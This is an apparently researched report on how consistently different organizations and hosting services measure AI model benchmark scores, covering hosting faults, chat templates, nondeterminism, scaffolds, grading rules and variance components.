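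Evaluators also have to decide how to handle broken tasks, which Seah and colleagues suggest they consider excluding. If ten of the 79 tasks were impossible to complete, dropping them would raise Model E's score from 67.5% to about 77%, so two evaluators with identical outputs could publish scores almost ten points apart.

### Why these designs don't measure evaluators

The hacking strand showed how sensitive the scores are to certain settings. To measure how much they depend on the evaluator, an organizer has to compare institutes at the same settings. Suppose one institute scores a model at 60% with the baseline settings, and another scores it at 52% with a higher temperature. The eight-point difference might come from the temperature, from an unnoticed difference between the institutes, or from both. If the second institute also runs the baseline and gets 57%, then three points come from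 the institute and five from the temperature, allowing for variation between runs.

The hacking strand seemed to have such a shared baseline. The institutes ran it to check that their set-ups were consistent, which implies that they made some comparison, but the report's text and captions give no baseline score for any individual institute. The statistical model includes terms for the task, the benchmark, the AI model, the token limit, the tools, the prompt and the temperature, but none for the institute. If the institutes differed and each had changed different settings, the model would have attributed some of the difference between institutes to the settings.

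The fault analysis also counts 790 Intercode attempts per model, ten for each of 79 tasks. Three full baselines would have produced 2,370. Either the analysts used one institute's runs for this part, or the institutes did not each run the whole baseline.

If they did, the logs could still yield an estimate of between-laboratory variance with little extra work. With a standard error of about 1.3 points for each institute, a gap of more than about 3.5 points between any two would be unlikely to arise by chance. The institutes could also apply the chi-squared test from key comparisons, which has a limit of 6.0 for three participants. With only three institutes, the variance estimate would be rough, but it would cover every step from hosting to grading.

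The sensitivity tests are still useful, and in metrology they would help an institute fill in its uncertainty budget. If Model E's score drops sharply at high temperatures, an evaluator knows to fix and report the temperature. But a budget includes only the sources of error that someone thought of, which may be why national institutes once disagreed so widely about the Planck constant. The parsing fault that lowered Singapore's arithmetic score by several points in 2024 is unlikely to have been on anyone's list of settings to vary. It was found because other institutes had run the same test.

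The same limitation applies to the two language exercises. Singapore's central role kept the harness and settings the same across languages and spared smaller institutes the cost of running models. But any fault in Moonshot or in Singapore's hosting would have affected every result, and only the Japanese and Australian reruns of the second exercise could have exposed it. In the third exercise, Korea ran Model A five times at each of eleven temperatures and found that temperature had no significant effect. If Korea used the same tasks, some of those runs were probably near Singapore's settings and could have provided another check, but the report contains no comparison with Singapore's scores.

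### After the third exercise

The members' next joint product was the July 2026 guidance on automatically graded evaluations. UK AISI's account of the third exercise mentions no plan for a fourth. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated its page on the second exercise in June 2026, also without mentioning a new exercise. The members may be planning one that they haven't announced on these pages.

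## One open-weight model on many hosting services

When Japan and Australia reran Singapore's tests in 2025, they hosted the models slightly differently, and the published figures don't show how much that mattered. Other organizations have measured the effect of hosting directly, by sending the same tasks to one model on many hosts. They use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download and run. In late 2025 at least 23 companies sold access to the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, according to Li, He and colleagues (2026) in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*

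Before the organizer of a chemistry comparison sends out samples, it checks that all the containers hold nearly the same material. The equivalent step in an AI comparison is to check whether 23 services that use the same model name all provide the same model.

### gpt-oss-120b on eleven hosts, then fifteen

In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested it on eleven hosts with AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The company ran the set 32 times on each host, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores on 15 August and again five days later.

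| Host | 15 August (%) | 20 August (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six hosts, including Cerebras and Together AI | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | not listed |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of models, which probably explains its score, although the company had claimed in a press release that they "retain original accuracy". Azure's problem was an old version of vLLM, a popular inference engine (the software that runs a model and returns its output), which ignored the reasoning setting and ran every request at medium effort. The score rose by 13 points after Microsoft updated the software. Two evaluators who tested gpt-oss-120b on Azure a week apart could therefore have reported scores that differed by 13 points under the same model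 name.

With only 30 problems, the median score usually changes in steps of 3.3 points. Services tied at 93.3% may differ slightly, and Amazon's one-step decline may be due to chance.

A year later, the company began publishing a more careful comparison, the Endpoint Accuracy Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs the official weights on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings and uses the results as reference values. Each host gets 500 tool-calling tasks, in which the model requests that a program be run, such as a web search. These tasks are run three times. Each host also gets 250 very hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents, both run ten times. The index is the average of the host's three results, each as a percentage of its reference value.

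By November 2026 the index covered fifteen hosts of gpt-oss-120b, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Ten were between 97% and 104%. The other five were Novita (93%), Cerebras (92%), Groq (90%), Together AI (81%) and Google Vertex (78%). The standard deviation across all fifteen is about 7%, and the two lowest hosts account for roughly two-thirds of the variance. If each evaluator picked one of these hosts at random, their scores on a benchmark where the reference score is 60% would have a standard deviation of about four points, even if they all used the same harness.

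That estimate is probably too high for an ordinary benchmark, because the index favors difficult tasks that expose hosting faults. It also depends on the model. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within its uncertainty, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it. A host can exceed 100% by chance or because the reference set-up is not the best one. The set-up is carefully documented, but nobody has shown that it is the right way to run the weights.

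### When Kimi K2 calls a tool

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI received complaints that its open-weight model Kimi K2 made faulty tool calls on some hosts. It responded with a test of 4,000 requests, described in its *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The model can answer each request in text or call a tool. Moonshot scores a host on whether its tool calls follow the required format and on whether it calls a tool for the same requests as Moonshot's own service, measured by an F1 score. The table shows some of the November 2025 results for the version Kimi K2 0905.

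| Host | Tool calls | Valid format (%) | Agreement with Moonshot on when to call (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100 | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100 | 80 or more |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 72 | 80 or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100 | 70 |
| Nebius | 644 | 84 | 51 |

Groq's calls were all valid, but it often made them on different requests than Moonshot did. Together AI made calls on mostly the same requests as Moonshot, but some of its calls were invalid. Checking only one of these properties would have missed the problem at one of the two hosts.

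The format results form two clusters, like those from laboratories that reported two chemical forms of one substance. Nine services scored above 96%, and six results were between 72% and 76%. The lower group includes plain copies of vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source inference engines, so the four commercial hosts in that group were probably running similar software without an extra step to enforce the format.

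Moonshot also reran its own service several times, and the F1 against its original answers averaged only 84%. If both runs made 1,274 calls, about 1,070 of them would be on the same requests, so roughly 400 of the 4,000 requests would have led to a call in one run but not the other. These reruns measure repeatability, which limits what the test can detect. Moonshot treats anything above 80% as acceptable. For another version, K2 Thinking, the reruns averaged 76%, and the pass mark is 73%.

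Moonshot has a commercial interest in these results, since it competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own service as the reference. It published the test software and half of the requests, so others can check at least part of its work.

### What hosts change

Hosts often store the weights at reduced precision, which is called quantization. Developers commonly train and release weights as 16-bit numbers. Rounding them to 8 bits halves the memory they take up, and rounding to 4 bits halves it again but leaves only 16 possible values for each number. Rounding slightly shifts the scores the model gives to candidate tokens, and sometimes a different token scores highest. Low precision isn't always a departure from the original release. For example, OpenAI released most of gpt-oss-120b's weights in a 4-bit format.

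*DiFR* (2025) includes a small study of Llama 3.1 8B that ran the model at several precisions and measured how far each version's outputs diverged from those of the 16-bit version. The study then sent the same 2,000 prompts to five hosts. Outputs from Silicon Flow, which advertises 8-bit precision, diverged about as much as those of the study's own 8-bit version. Outputs from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. According to the paper, a larger divergence indicates a different configuration, not necessarily a worse model.

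Chat templates are another source of error. A template turns a conversation into the single text that a model reads, with markers to show who is speaking. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's tool-calling results with Kimi K2 on vLLM. On the first try, only 218 calls were valid, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. The engineer found three faults:

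1. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the settings that the template explicitly declared. It silently dropped the one that adds a marker to open the model's turn, so the model often carried on the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
3. vLLM's parser expected each call's identifier to have a certain prefix and threw away otherwise valid calls without it.

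After Moonshot corrected the template, about 1,000 calls were valid, with the weights unchanged. The remaining failures occurred partly because the model called tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's service prevents this by blocking any token that would lead to such a call. It also corrects identifiers in the conversation before the model reads it. Its 100% therefore reflects both the weights and this extra software, while the 76% for vLLM is closer to what the weights do without that help. Researchers studying the model may want the vLLM figure, although customers choosing a service need the figure for that service.

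Hosts also limit how much text a model can read or write. Artificial Analysis found that, on the hard academic questions, the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference score or less because the model ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Hosts may accept less input than the model was designed for, which cuts off long documents.

Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, compared hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Some hosts cut off outputs before the limit Epoch had requested. Others rejected requests that came too quickly. Epoch retried up to three times and then counted the task as failed, so some low scores reflect overloaded servers. When Epoch reached Amazon's service through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many hosts, the reasoning setting did not reach the service, so gpt-oss-120b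 performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

Some failures are hard for a harness to recognize. Li and colleagues found hosts that returned an empty reply with a code meaning success, which an evaluator could easily grade as a wrong answer. Price is little help in avoiding bad hosts, since most prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own. (Several members of the team work for the company whose service supplied the data.)

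Epoch found that hosts served a newer model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. That is inconvenient for evaluators, who usually want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often produces different outputs. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, which makes the total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

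The number of requests a host processes in one batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers, which can slightly change the sums. These differences are usually harmless, but when two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, they can change which one the model picks. The rest of the output may then diverge.

Longer outputs are more likely to change between reruns. If the model's most likely next token changed once in every 10,000 tokens (an invented rate), a 50-token answer would change in about 0.5% of reruns and a 5,000-token chain of reasoning in about 39%. Many of the changed outputs would still reach the same final answer, so the score would vary less than the text.

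For reasoning models, the random choice of tokens adds more variation, and evaluators can't always turn it off. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1 when its models reason before answering. When Epoch ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and scores also varied in this range when Epoch kept the set-up the same. A six-point gap between two hosts would therefore mean little if each had run the benchmark only once.

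This is why the index repeats its tasks and calculates each host's uncertainty from the variation between runs.

### Closed models

Only the developer and perhaps a few partner companies can run a closed model, so nobody else can set up a reference copy. Outsiders found the faults in Azure's and vLLM's versions of open models because they could compare those versions with other hosts' versions. With a closed model, outsiders may have only one service to test.

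Developers can silently revise a model under the same product name, so some also offer dated snapshots, which have a release date in the name and are meant to stay fixed. A snapshot can keep the weights constant, but the inference engine, the template and the token limits may still change. Azure's 13-point improvement came from a software update alone. Li and colleagues compared the first and last weeks of their data for several open models and found that hosts had generally become faster, though the comparison doesn't cover accuracy.

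During training and final adjustments, a developer saves many checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages. Two institutes that get access to an unreleased model a month apart may therefore test different checkpoints under the same name, and neither would know unless the developer told them.

Safeguards can make an even larger difference. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, and the developer's filters block a fifth of the tasks, regardless of difficulty. An evaluator with the filters on would report 48%, while one with them off would report 60%. The Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the host and whether safeguards were on, and to justify their choice about safeguards. These records can explain a disagreement, but only if the developer has told the evaluators what they were given.

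### Giving every participant the same model

For an open-weight model, the organizer can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Each participant calculates the hash of its own copy and checks that it matches the published one. The hash should cover the template and configuration files as well as the weights. A hash of the weights alone would not have caught the Kimi K2 template faults, because the weights were correct. Even a hash of all these files can't detect bugs in the engine. A customer who rents a model can't calculate the hash, since the files are on the host's servers.

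The organizer could instead run one copy and have every participant use it. The participants' scores would differ only because of their own choices and chance. Scores in evaluators' reports on rented models would vary more than this comparison measures, because the hosting services also differ. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists the hardware, software versions and launch settings for each reference model, and an organizer would need the same level of detail. All three reference models run on eight high-end Nvidia chips, so running a shared copy would be expensive but feasible for a government institute. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the shared copy and promise not to change it until everyone had finished.

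The organizer could also have every participant send a short set of check questions to its copy of the model. The organizer should supply the complete prompts and grade the raw outputs itself, so that differences between the participants' harnesses don't affect the check. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* works roughly like this, replaying Moonshot's requests to a host and comparing the results with stored answers from the official service. Participants could run the questions at the start and end of their testing, as the institutes weighed their kilograms before and after the trip.

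A short check of this kind can miss real faults. Suppose a fault lowers the model's success rate on 100 check questions from 80% to 70%. If two participants each ask every question once, the difference between their scores has a standard error of up to 6 points, and the organizer could easily miss the fault. Repeating each question ten times would cut the error to about 2 points but take ten times as many requests. The questions also have to test whatever the main benchmark depends on. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer suite of six tests, including one for sampling settings, two for images and one with long mathematical outputs that expose rounding faults. The suite takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Some questions should stay private, because hosts that know them could give them special treatment, as laboratories do with labeled blood samples.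 Moonshot published only half of its requests.

The check that takes the least work is the one the Network recommends, comparing results with the developer's published scores, and it can catch many of the faults described here. Epoch does much the same when it uses outside hosts, and calls the work laborious and costly. However, the check also makes participants' results less independent. An organizer could reduce this problem by having participants check their host on a benchmark with published scores, then running the comparison on a benchmark without them. Participants would still discover most cases of a badly hosted model, but nobody would know what score to expect in the comparison itself.

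## Published benchmark scores rerun by other organizations

Evaluators who check their set-up against a developer's published score are making an unplanned comparison of two organizations' measurements of the same model. These comparisons take little extra work, because each organization ran the benchmark for its own reasons, and they are available even for closed models. But no organizer specified the measurand, checked that every organization had the same comparison sample, or kept the results secret until all of them were in.

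If two organizations publish matching scores for the same model and benchmark, their procedures, from hosting to grading, probably give similar results in that case, unless the later organization adjusted its procedure until the scores matched. If the scores differ, any step could be the cause, and the organizations seldom publish enough detail for a reader to find out which.

### Eight developers and Epoch AI

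Epoch AI compared developers' published scores with its own results on GPQA Diamond, the 198 science tasks it also used to compare hosts. It used the strongest model it had tested from each of eight developers. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third-party evaluator that Mistral endorsed.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
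| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, which was between 2 and 3.2 points. No difference was larger than one standard error, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

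This test could easily miss a real difference. Epoch's standard error mostly reflects variation from the choice of tasks, which cancels here because both sides ran the same tasks. If the standard errors matched the chance variation in the differences between the two sides' scores, the eight squared ratios would add up to about 8. They add up to 3.0, and a sum that small would occur by chance only about 7% of the time.

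A reader can learn more by taking the models together. Among the seven pairs without Mistral, the published score is higher in six, and the average difference is 1.1 points. A t-test on the seven differences gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is modest evidence that developers' figures run about one point high, which would matter to few readers. (With Mistral's third-party score included, the average is 0.7 points and chance could easily explain it.)

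The pairs also give a rough reproducibility standard deviation of about 1.2 points. This is the square root of the average variance over the eight models, where each model's variance is estimated as half the squared difference between its two results. The standard deviation is small, but GPQA is a very simple benchmark, since the model only has to pick one of four answers. Epoch AI describes it as having few moving parts, but found that four popular harnesses word the prompt differently and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1.

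### Rerunning HELM

HELM, a harness and leaderboard from Stanford University, publishes its scores task by task, so anyone who reruns it can look for the cause of a difference. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, did this as part of a volunteer project that collects evaluation results in a common format. They reran three older open models with about seven billion parameters each on 14 HELM benchmarks, which made 42 comparisons. In 39 of them, they could match the official tasks with their own. Most scores then agreed, and they traced the main exceptions to three causes:

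1. **Different tasks.** In a benchmark about matching product listings, HELM draws 1,000 examples with a fixed random seed, so every run should draw the same ones. A newer version of a data-processing library had put the rows in a different order, and the same seed drew different examples. All 1,000 identification numbers matched, but none of the tasks did. This spoiled the comparison for all three models.
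2. **Empty answers.** On one reasoning benchmark, HELM cuts off the model's output at the first line break. In the official run of Pythia-6.9B, every answer began with a line break, so the software reduced it to nothing and scored it zero. The rerun produced answers that scored low but above zero. The official run had gone through the hosting company Together AI, while the rerun used the team's own copy of the model.
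3. **Random sampling.** A benchmark of factual recall uses a temperature of 1, so a model's answers vary from run to run. About 92% of the scores matched for each of the three models. The official records also held one answer per task, where the rerun kept five.

Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia. The team suspects the software that ran the model but could not separate that from other explanations.

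The 92% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two runs agree on most tasks if the model nearly always fails. When a model succeeds on each task with probability p, two independent runs agree on a task with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 92% for p = 4%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which raises the agreement further. Two evaluators could therefore agree on 92% of tasks while rarely recording successes on the same ones.

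This rerun resembles a collaborative study with two participants, one of whom had already seen the other's results. It tested how well a second team could repeat HELM's procedure on small models from 2023. Results would probably differ more between evaluators who use different harnesses. The mismatched product-listing tasks would have been very hard to detect from total scores alone, because both runs appeared to use the same 1,000 examples.

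### A hundred thousand results, few of them paired

A related project, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), tried to measure how often organizations disagree across the whole public record. It analyzed 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which 30 organizations had contributed by June 2026. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 101,843.) It flags a difference when the highest and lowest scores from different reporting parties are more than 5% of the metric's range apart, which is five points on a scale from 0 to 100.

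Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, which leaves about 900 where a comparison might be possible. Of these, 7.2% had a flagged difference. When Reuel and colleagues looked only at cases where several organizations had scored a model on the same metric, 94 of 181 (51.9%) were flagged. The first percentage is probably much lower because most of the 900 combinations have no metric that two parties both reported. The 51.9% figure is therefore closer to the share of comparable results that differ.

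But the rule doesn't account for chance, so 51.9% doesn't mean that evaluators' methods differ half the time. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) includes 23 runs of an identical configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of the variation came from the LLM judge, which wrote new grading criteria for every run. If two evaluators each ran this benchmark once with the same set-up, their scores would be more than five points apart about half the time.

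A flagged difference can also arise because organizations tested different models or settings under the same name. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, 166 models had scores from at least two organizations, and only six were flagged. One was Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to the British non-profit Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 models vary widely in size, so the two organizations may have tested different ones. Size can't explain GPT-5's scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, which range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organizations, but the organizations may have used different reasoning settings.

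If a database records a copied score as a second organization's result, the two organizations will appear to agree perfectly, even though only one ran the benchmark. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 took some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports. Only eight reran the rivals under one set-up.

### Harnesses and scaffolds

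The best-known disagreement between published scores concerns LLaMA-65B, which Meta released in 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, one evaluation harness gave it 63.7% and another 48.8%. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) attributes the gap to how the harnesses word the prompt and extract the answer. It credits the higher score to code from the University of California, Berkeley, whereas Batzner and colleagues credit it to HELM.

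The scaffold similarly affects scores on agent benchmarks. Epoch found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Varying the prompt and temperature on GPQA made no statistically significant difference. Epoch considers the scaffold the biggest influence on agent scores, although for open-weight models the host can matter as much or more. For its *State of Evaluation Study* (2025), Vector Institute ran 11 models on 16 benchmarks with a general-purpose scaffold, and all of them did poorly on SWE-bench Verified.

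A scaffold can also help one model and hurt another. Batzner and colleagues report the following scores for two Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers.

| Model | CORE-Agent scaffold (%) | Claude Code scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 |

An evaluator using CORE-Agent would have concluded that the newer model was worse, while one using Claude Code would have concluded that it was far better. On this 45-task benchmark, the older model's two scores differ by only four tasks, which could be chance, but the newer model's differ by 16, which is very unlikely to be chance.

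The programming interface a harness uses to send requests can change a score. The developer MiniMax reported a score 23 points higher on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench through its own interface than through the standard one that most harnesses use. Many independent evaluators choose the standard interface because it works with nearly every model, and they would have measured a score well below MiniMax's own.

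### One set of outputs, several scores

Masters and colleagues scored saved outputs again under different rules. Because the outputs stayed the same, any change in the results came from the scoring, not from the model or the harness's earlier steps.

| Benchmark | What changed | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Code that runs the tests | 0.6 |
| GPQA | Rule for extracting the answer | 1.0 |
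| BrowseComp (web research) | Grader, either a fixed rule or an LLM judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Whether to check the final database or the steps taken | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science contests) | Whether to count above-median entries or only gold medals | 20.9 |

The scoring rule made little difference for short answers but a great deal for long chains of actions, where evaluators have more choices about what counts as success. On τ-bench, changing the rule reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-Bench, the same entries scored 34.2% under one definition of passing and 13.3% under the other. The two scores measure different things, but a reader who sees only "MLE-Bench pass rate" can't tell which one an organization measured.

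Scores also depend on how missing results are counted. Two teams ran GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified with different scaffolds. One agent submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 problems, and the other submitted none for four. Their scores differ by 15.6 points if missing solutions count as failures and by 13.3 points if only submitted solutions count. Masters and colleagues also audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and none of the repositories reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score. Without that number, an outsider usually couldn't recalculate a score under the other rule.

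### What developers publish

An organization can repeat another's measurement only if it knows how the measurement was made. In the *Evaluation Cards* data, 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the few settings, such as temperature and token limit, that Reuel and colleagues consider the minimum for a rerun. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developer's entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluator's contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of this gap may come from how the data was collected, because much of it comes from leaderboards, and a setting may appear in a paper that nobody has entered into the database.

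*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, to assess three reports from spring 2025. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. Those seven include a full description of elicitation, the step that an outside evaluator would find hardest to guess. For any single evaluation, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports at least partly met no more than 11 criteria, and Google's no more than five. The reports are now more than a year old, and practice may have improved since Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies.

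Missing detail about a test's format can hide a real change in capability. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories that asked for one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, which requires every correct answer. o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI had stated which format it used but had not explained that it might be too easy to separate the two models, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. A reader of OpenAI's report alone would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at a skill relevant to biological weapons.

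Benchmark papers also often omit details of their evaluations. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their evaluations. Four papers on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66, and eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight fully specified the software environment in which the agent works, although scores on agent benchmarks depend more on the set-up than scores on question-and-answer benchmarks do.

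### Joint tests that measured different things

The US and UK institutes have arranged to test the same models before release, each using its own tests and methods. They published joint findings on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 a month later. Both institutes examined areas such as biology, hacking and software development. Two teams testing a model's hacking ability are more likely to find a dangerous skill than one, but a difference between their scores could come from the tasks as easily as from the institutes.

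In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and published the results that August. OpenAI's tests included ones for invented facts and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and Anthropic's included ones for flattery and willingness to help with misuse. An outside test can expose behaviour that a developer never thought to look for. But neither company reran the other's tests, so the exercise could not show whether two companies would get the same result from the same test on the same model.

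Neither the institutes nor the companies measured any quantity twice in these exercises. The closest thing to a repeated measurement of a frontier model is a pair of scores such as GPT-5's two on GPQA. Epoch ran the model without OpenAI's involvement, but it could see the published score. The first scores in the institutes' pilot on school arithmetic were more independent, but the pilot used an older model and an easy benchmark.

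### Chosen scores and known answers

Developers decide which scores to publish, so they can leave out a benchmark on which their model did badly, or try several prompts and report the best result. If a developer tries four equally good set-ups whose scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will on average be about one point higher than an outside evaluator gets with only one set-up. This would be enough to explain the 1.1-point difference in Epoch's table, although a better-tuned prompt would produce the same pattern.

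Evaluators who rerun a benchmark usually know the score they are expected to reach. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes Inspect Evals, a library of more than 70 benchmarks for the UK institute's harness. Before accepting a new implementation, the maintainers check whether its results fall within 5% of the reference scores, and investigate if they don't. Larger deviations are fairly common, because authors often don't publish their exact settings.

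The check catches bugs, but it also reduces the apparent spread of scores. If independent implementations gave scores with a standard deviation of five points around the reference, and contributors revised each one that fell more than five points away until it fell within that band, the accepted scores would have a standard deviation of roughly 2.7 points. Contributors would also revise some correct implementations, because they often run only 10 to 20% of a benchmark's tasks to save money. For a model that scores 60% on a 200-task benchmark, a run of 40 tasks would fall outside the band about half the time by chance alone.

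Large disagreements attract attention, so they are overrepresented in the published record. The LLaMA-65B discrepancy led to a lengthy investigation at Hugging Face, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, whereas agreement between two harnesses rarely gets written up. Masters and colleagues list 37 cases in which two codebases gave different results for the same evidence. The list shows how large the differences can be, but because they were looking for such cases, it can't show how common they are.

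## What the cases share, and a comparison designed for frontier models

The table sets the eight comparisons side by side, four from older fields and four from AI evaluation.

| Case | Comparison sample | Participants | Results locked before sharing? | Reference value | Blinding | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilogram key comparisons | Each institute's own weights | Ten national institutes in the latest round | Yes, though the pilot sees them all | Weighted mean of the results | None | Public deviation, possibly revised claims |
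| Chemical and food schemes | Portions of one batch | Ten or more laboratories | Yes | Usually the participants' consensus | Rare | Customers and accreditors see the score |
| US clinical testing | Blood and similar material | About 2,500 laboratories for HbA1c | Yes, by law | Reference method or a group's average | Rare | Possible loss of the right to run the test |
| Microarray project | Four RNA samples | Three sites for each of five platforms | Organizers pooled the data | An older method, for about 1,000 genes | None | None |
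| 2024 pilot | Llama 3.1 405B | Three institutes | No | None | None | Singapore corrected its score |
| 2025 joint tests | Two models in each test | Nine Network members, who divided the work | No | Human graders' verdicts | Little; some graders saw the LLM judge's verdicts | None |
| Hosting comparisons | One open-weight model | Up to 15 hosts | One organization ran every test | Official weights on the organizer's servers | Some requests stay private | Public ranking |
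| Rerun benchmark scores | Models with the same name | A developer and one or more outsiders | No, the first score is public | Usually the developer's score | None | Seldom any |

In the kilogram, food and clinical comparisons, no participant except the pilot institute sees another's result before submitting its own. No comparison between AI evaluators has worked this way. The hosting comparisons avoid the problem of evaluators seeing each other's results early because one organization sends all the requests, but this also means they measure hosts, not evaluators.

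An American clinical laboratory can lose part of its business over a bad result, and in the blood-lead study, laboratories made far fewer errors on samples they knew were tests. Evaluators in the AI exercises risked only embarrassment, so they had less reason to polish their results, which helps an organizer who wants to measure the spread. That advantage would disappear if a regulator began to license evaluators based on their scores.

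No AI comparison exercise has had the same evaluators both follow a fixed procedure and use their own, so nobody knows how much of the spread in results comes from deliberate choices and how much from mistakes.

### What makes up the spread

In chemistry's standard model, a result is an overall mean plus a laboratory effect plus random error. For an AI evaluation it helps to split the laboratory effect into parts. If each evaluator runs the same n tasks m times, the variance of the evaluators' scores is roughly

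s_R² = s_method² + s_host² + s_grading² + s_slip² + s_ET²/n + s_run²/(n × m)

| Term | Where it comes from | Example | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_method² | Prompts, scaffold, reasoning effort | The US and UK scores on SQuAD 2.0 | More evaluators |
| s_host² | Different copies of the model | Azure's old version of vLLM | More evaluators, or one shared copy |
| s_grading² | Parsers, LLM judges, annotators | Japan's annotators and the LLM judge | More evaluators |
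| s_slip² | Mistakes in carrying out a plan | The reordered rows in the HELM rerun | More evaluators |
| s_ET² | An evaluator's troubles with particular tasks | A download that fails on one network | More tasks |
| s_run² | Chance differences between identical runs | Any rerun | More tasks or more runs |

The comparison doesn't show uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because everyone who runs the same benchmark shares it. A reader estimating how the model would do on new tasks has to add it back.

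Rerunning a whole benchmark a hundred times doesn't change the evaluator's method, host or grader. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows how much this can limit the reliability of LLM judges. The study split the variance in 350,000 judgments, made by nine LLM judges scoring answers from 0 to 5, into parts due to the AI system, the task, the judge and their combinations. Each judge favors some systems more than the other judges do, and this part of the error doesn't shrink as tasks are added. Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between systems. With the six current judges on the MT-Bench benchmark, a single judge's reliability can't exceed 0.798, however many tasks it grades. Including three weaker or duplicate judges lowers this ceiling to 0.6.

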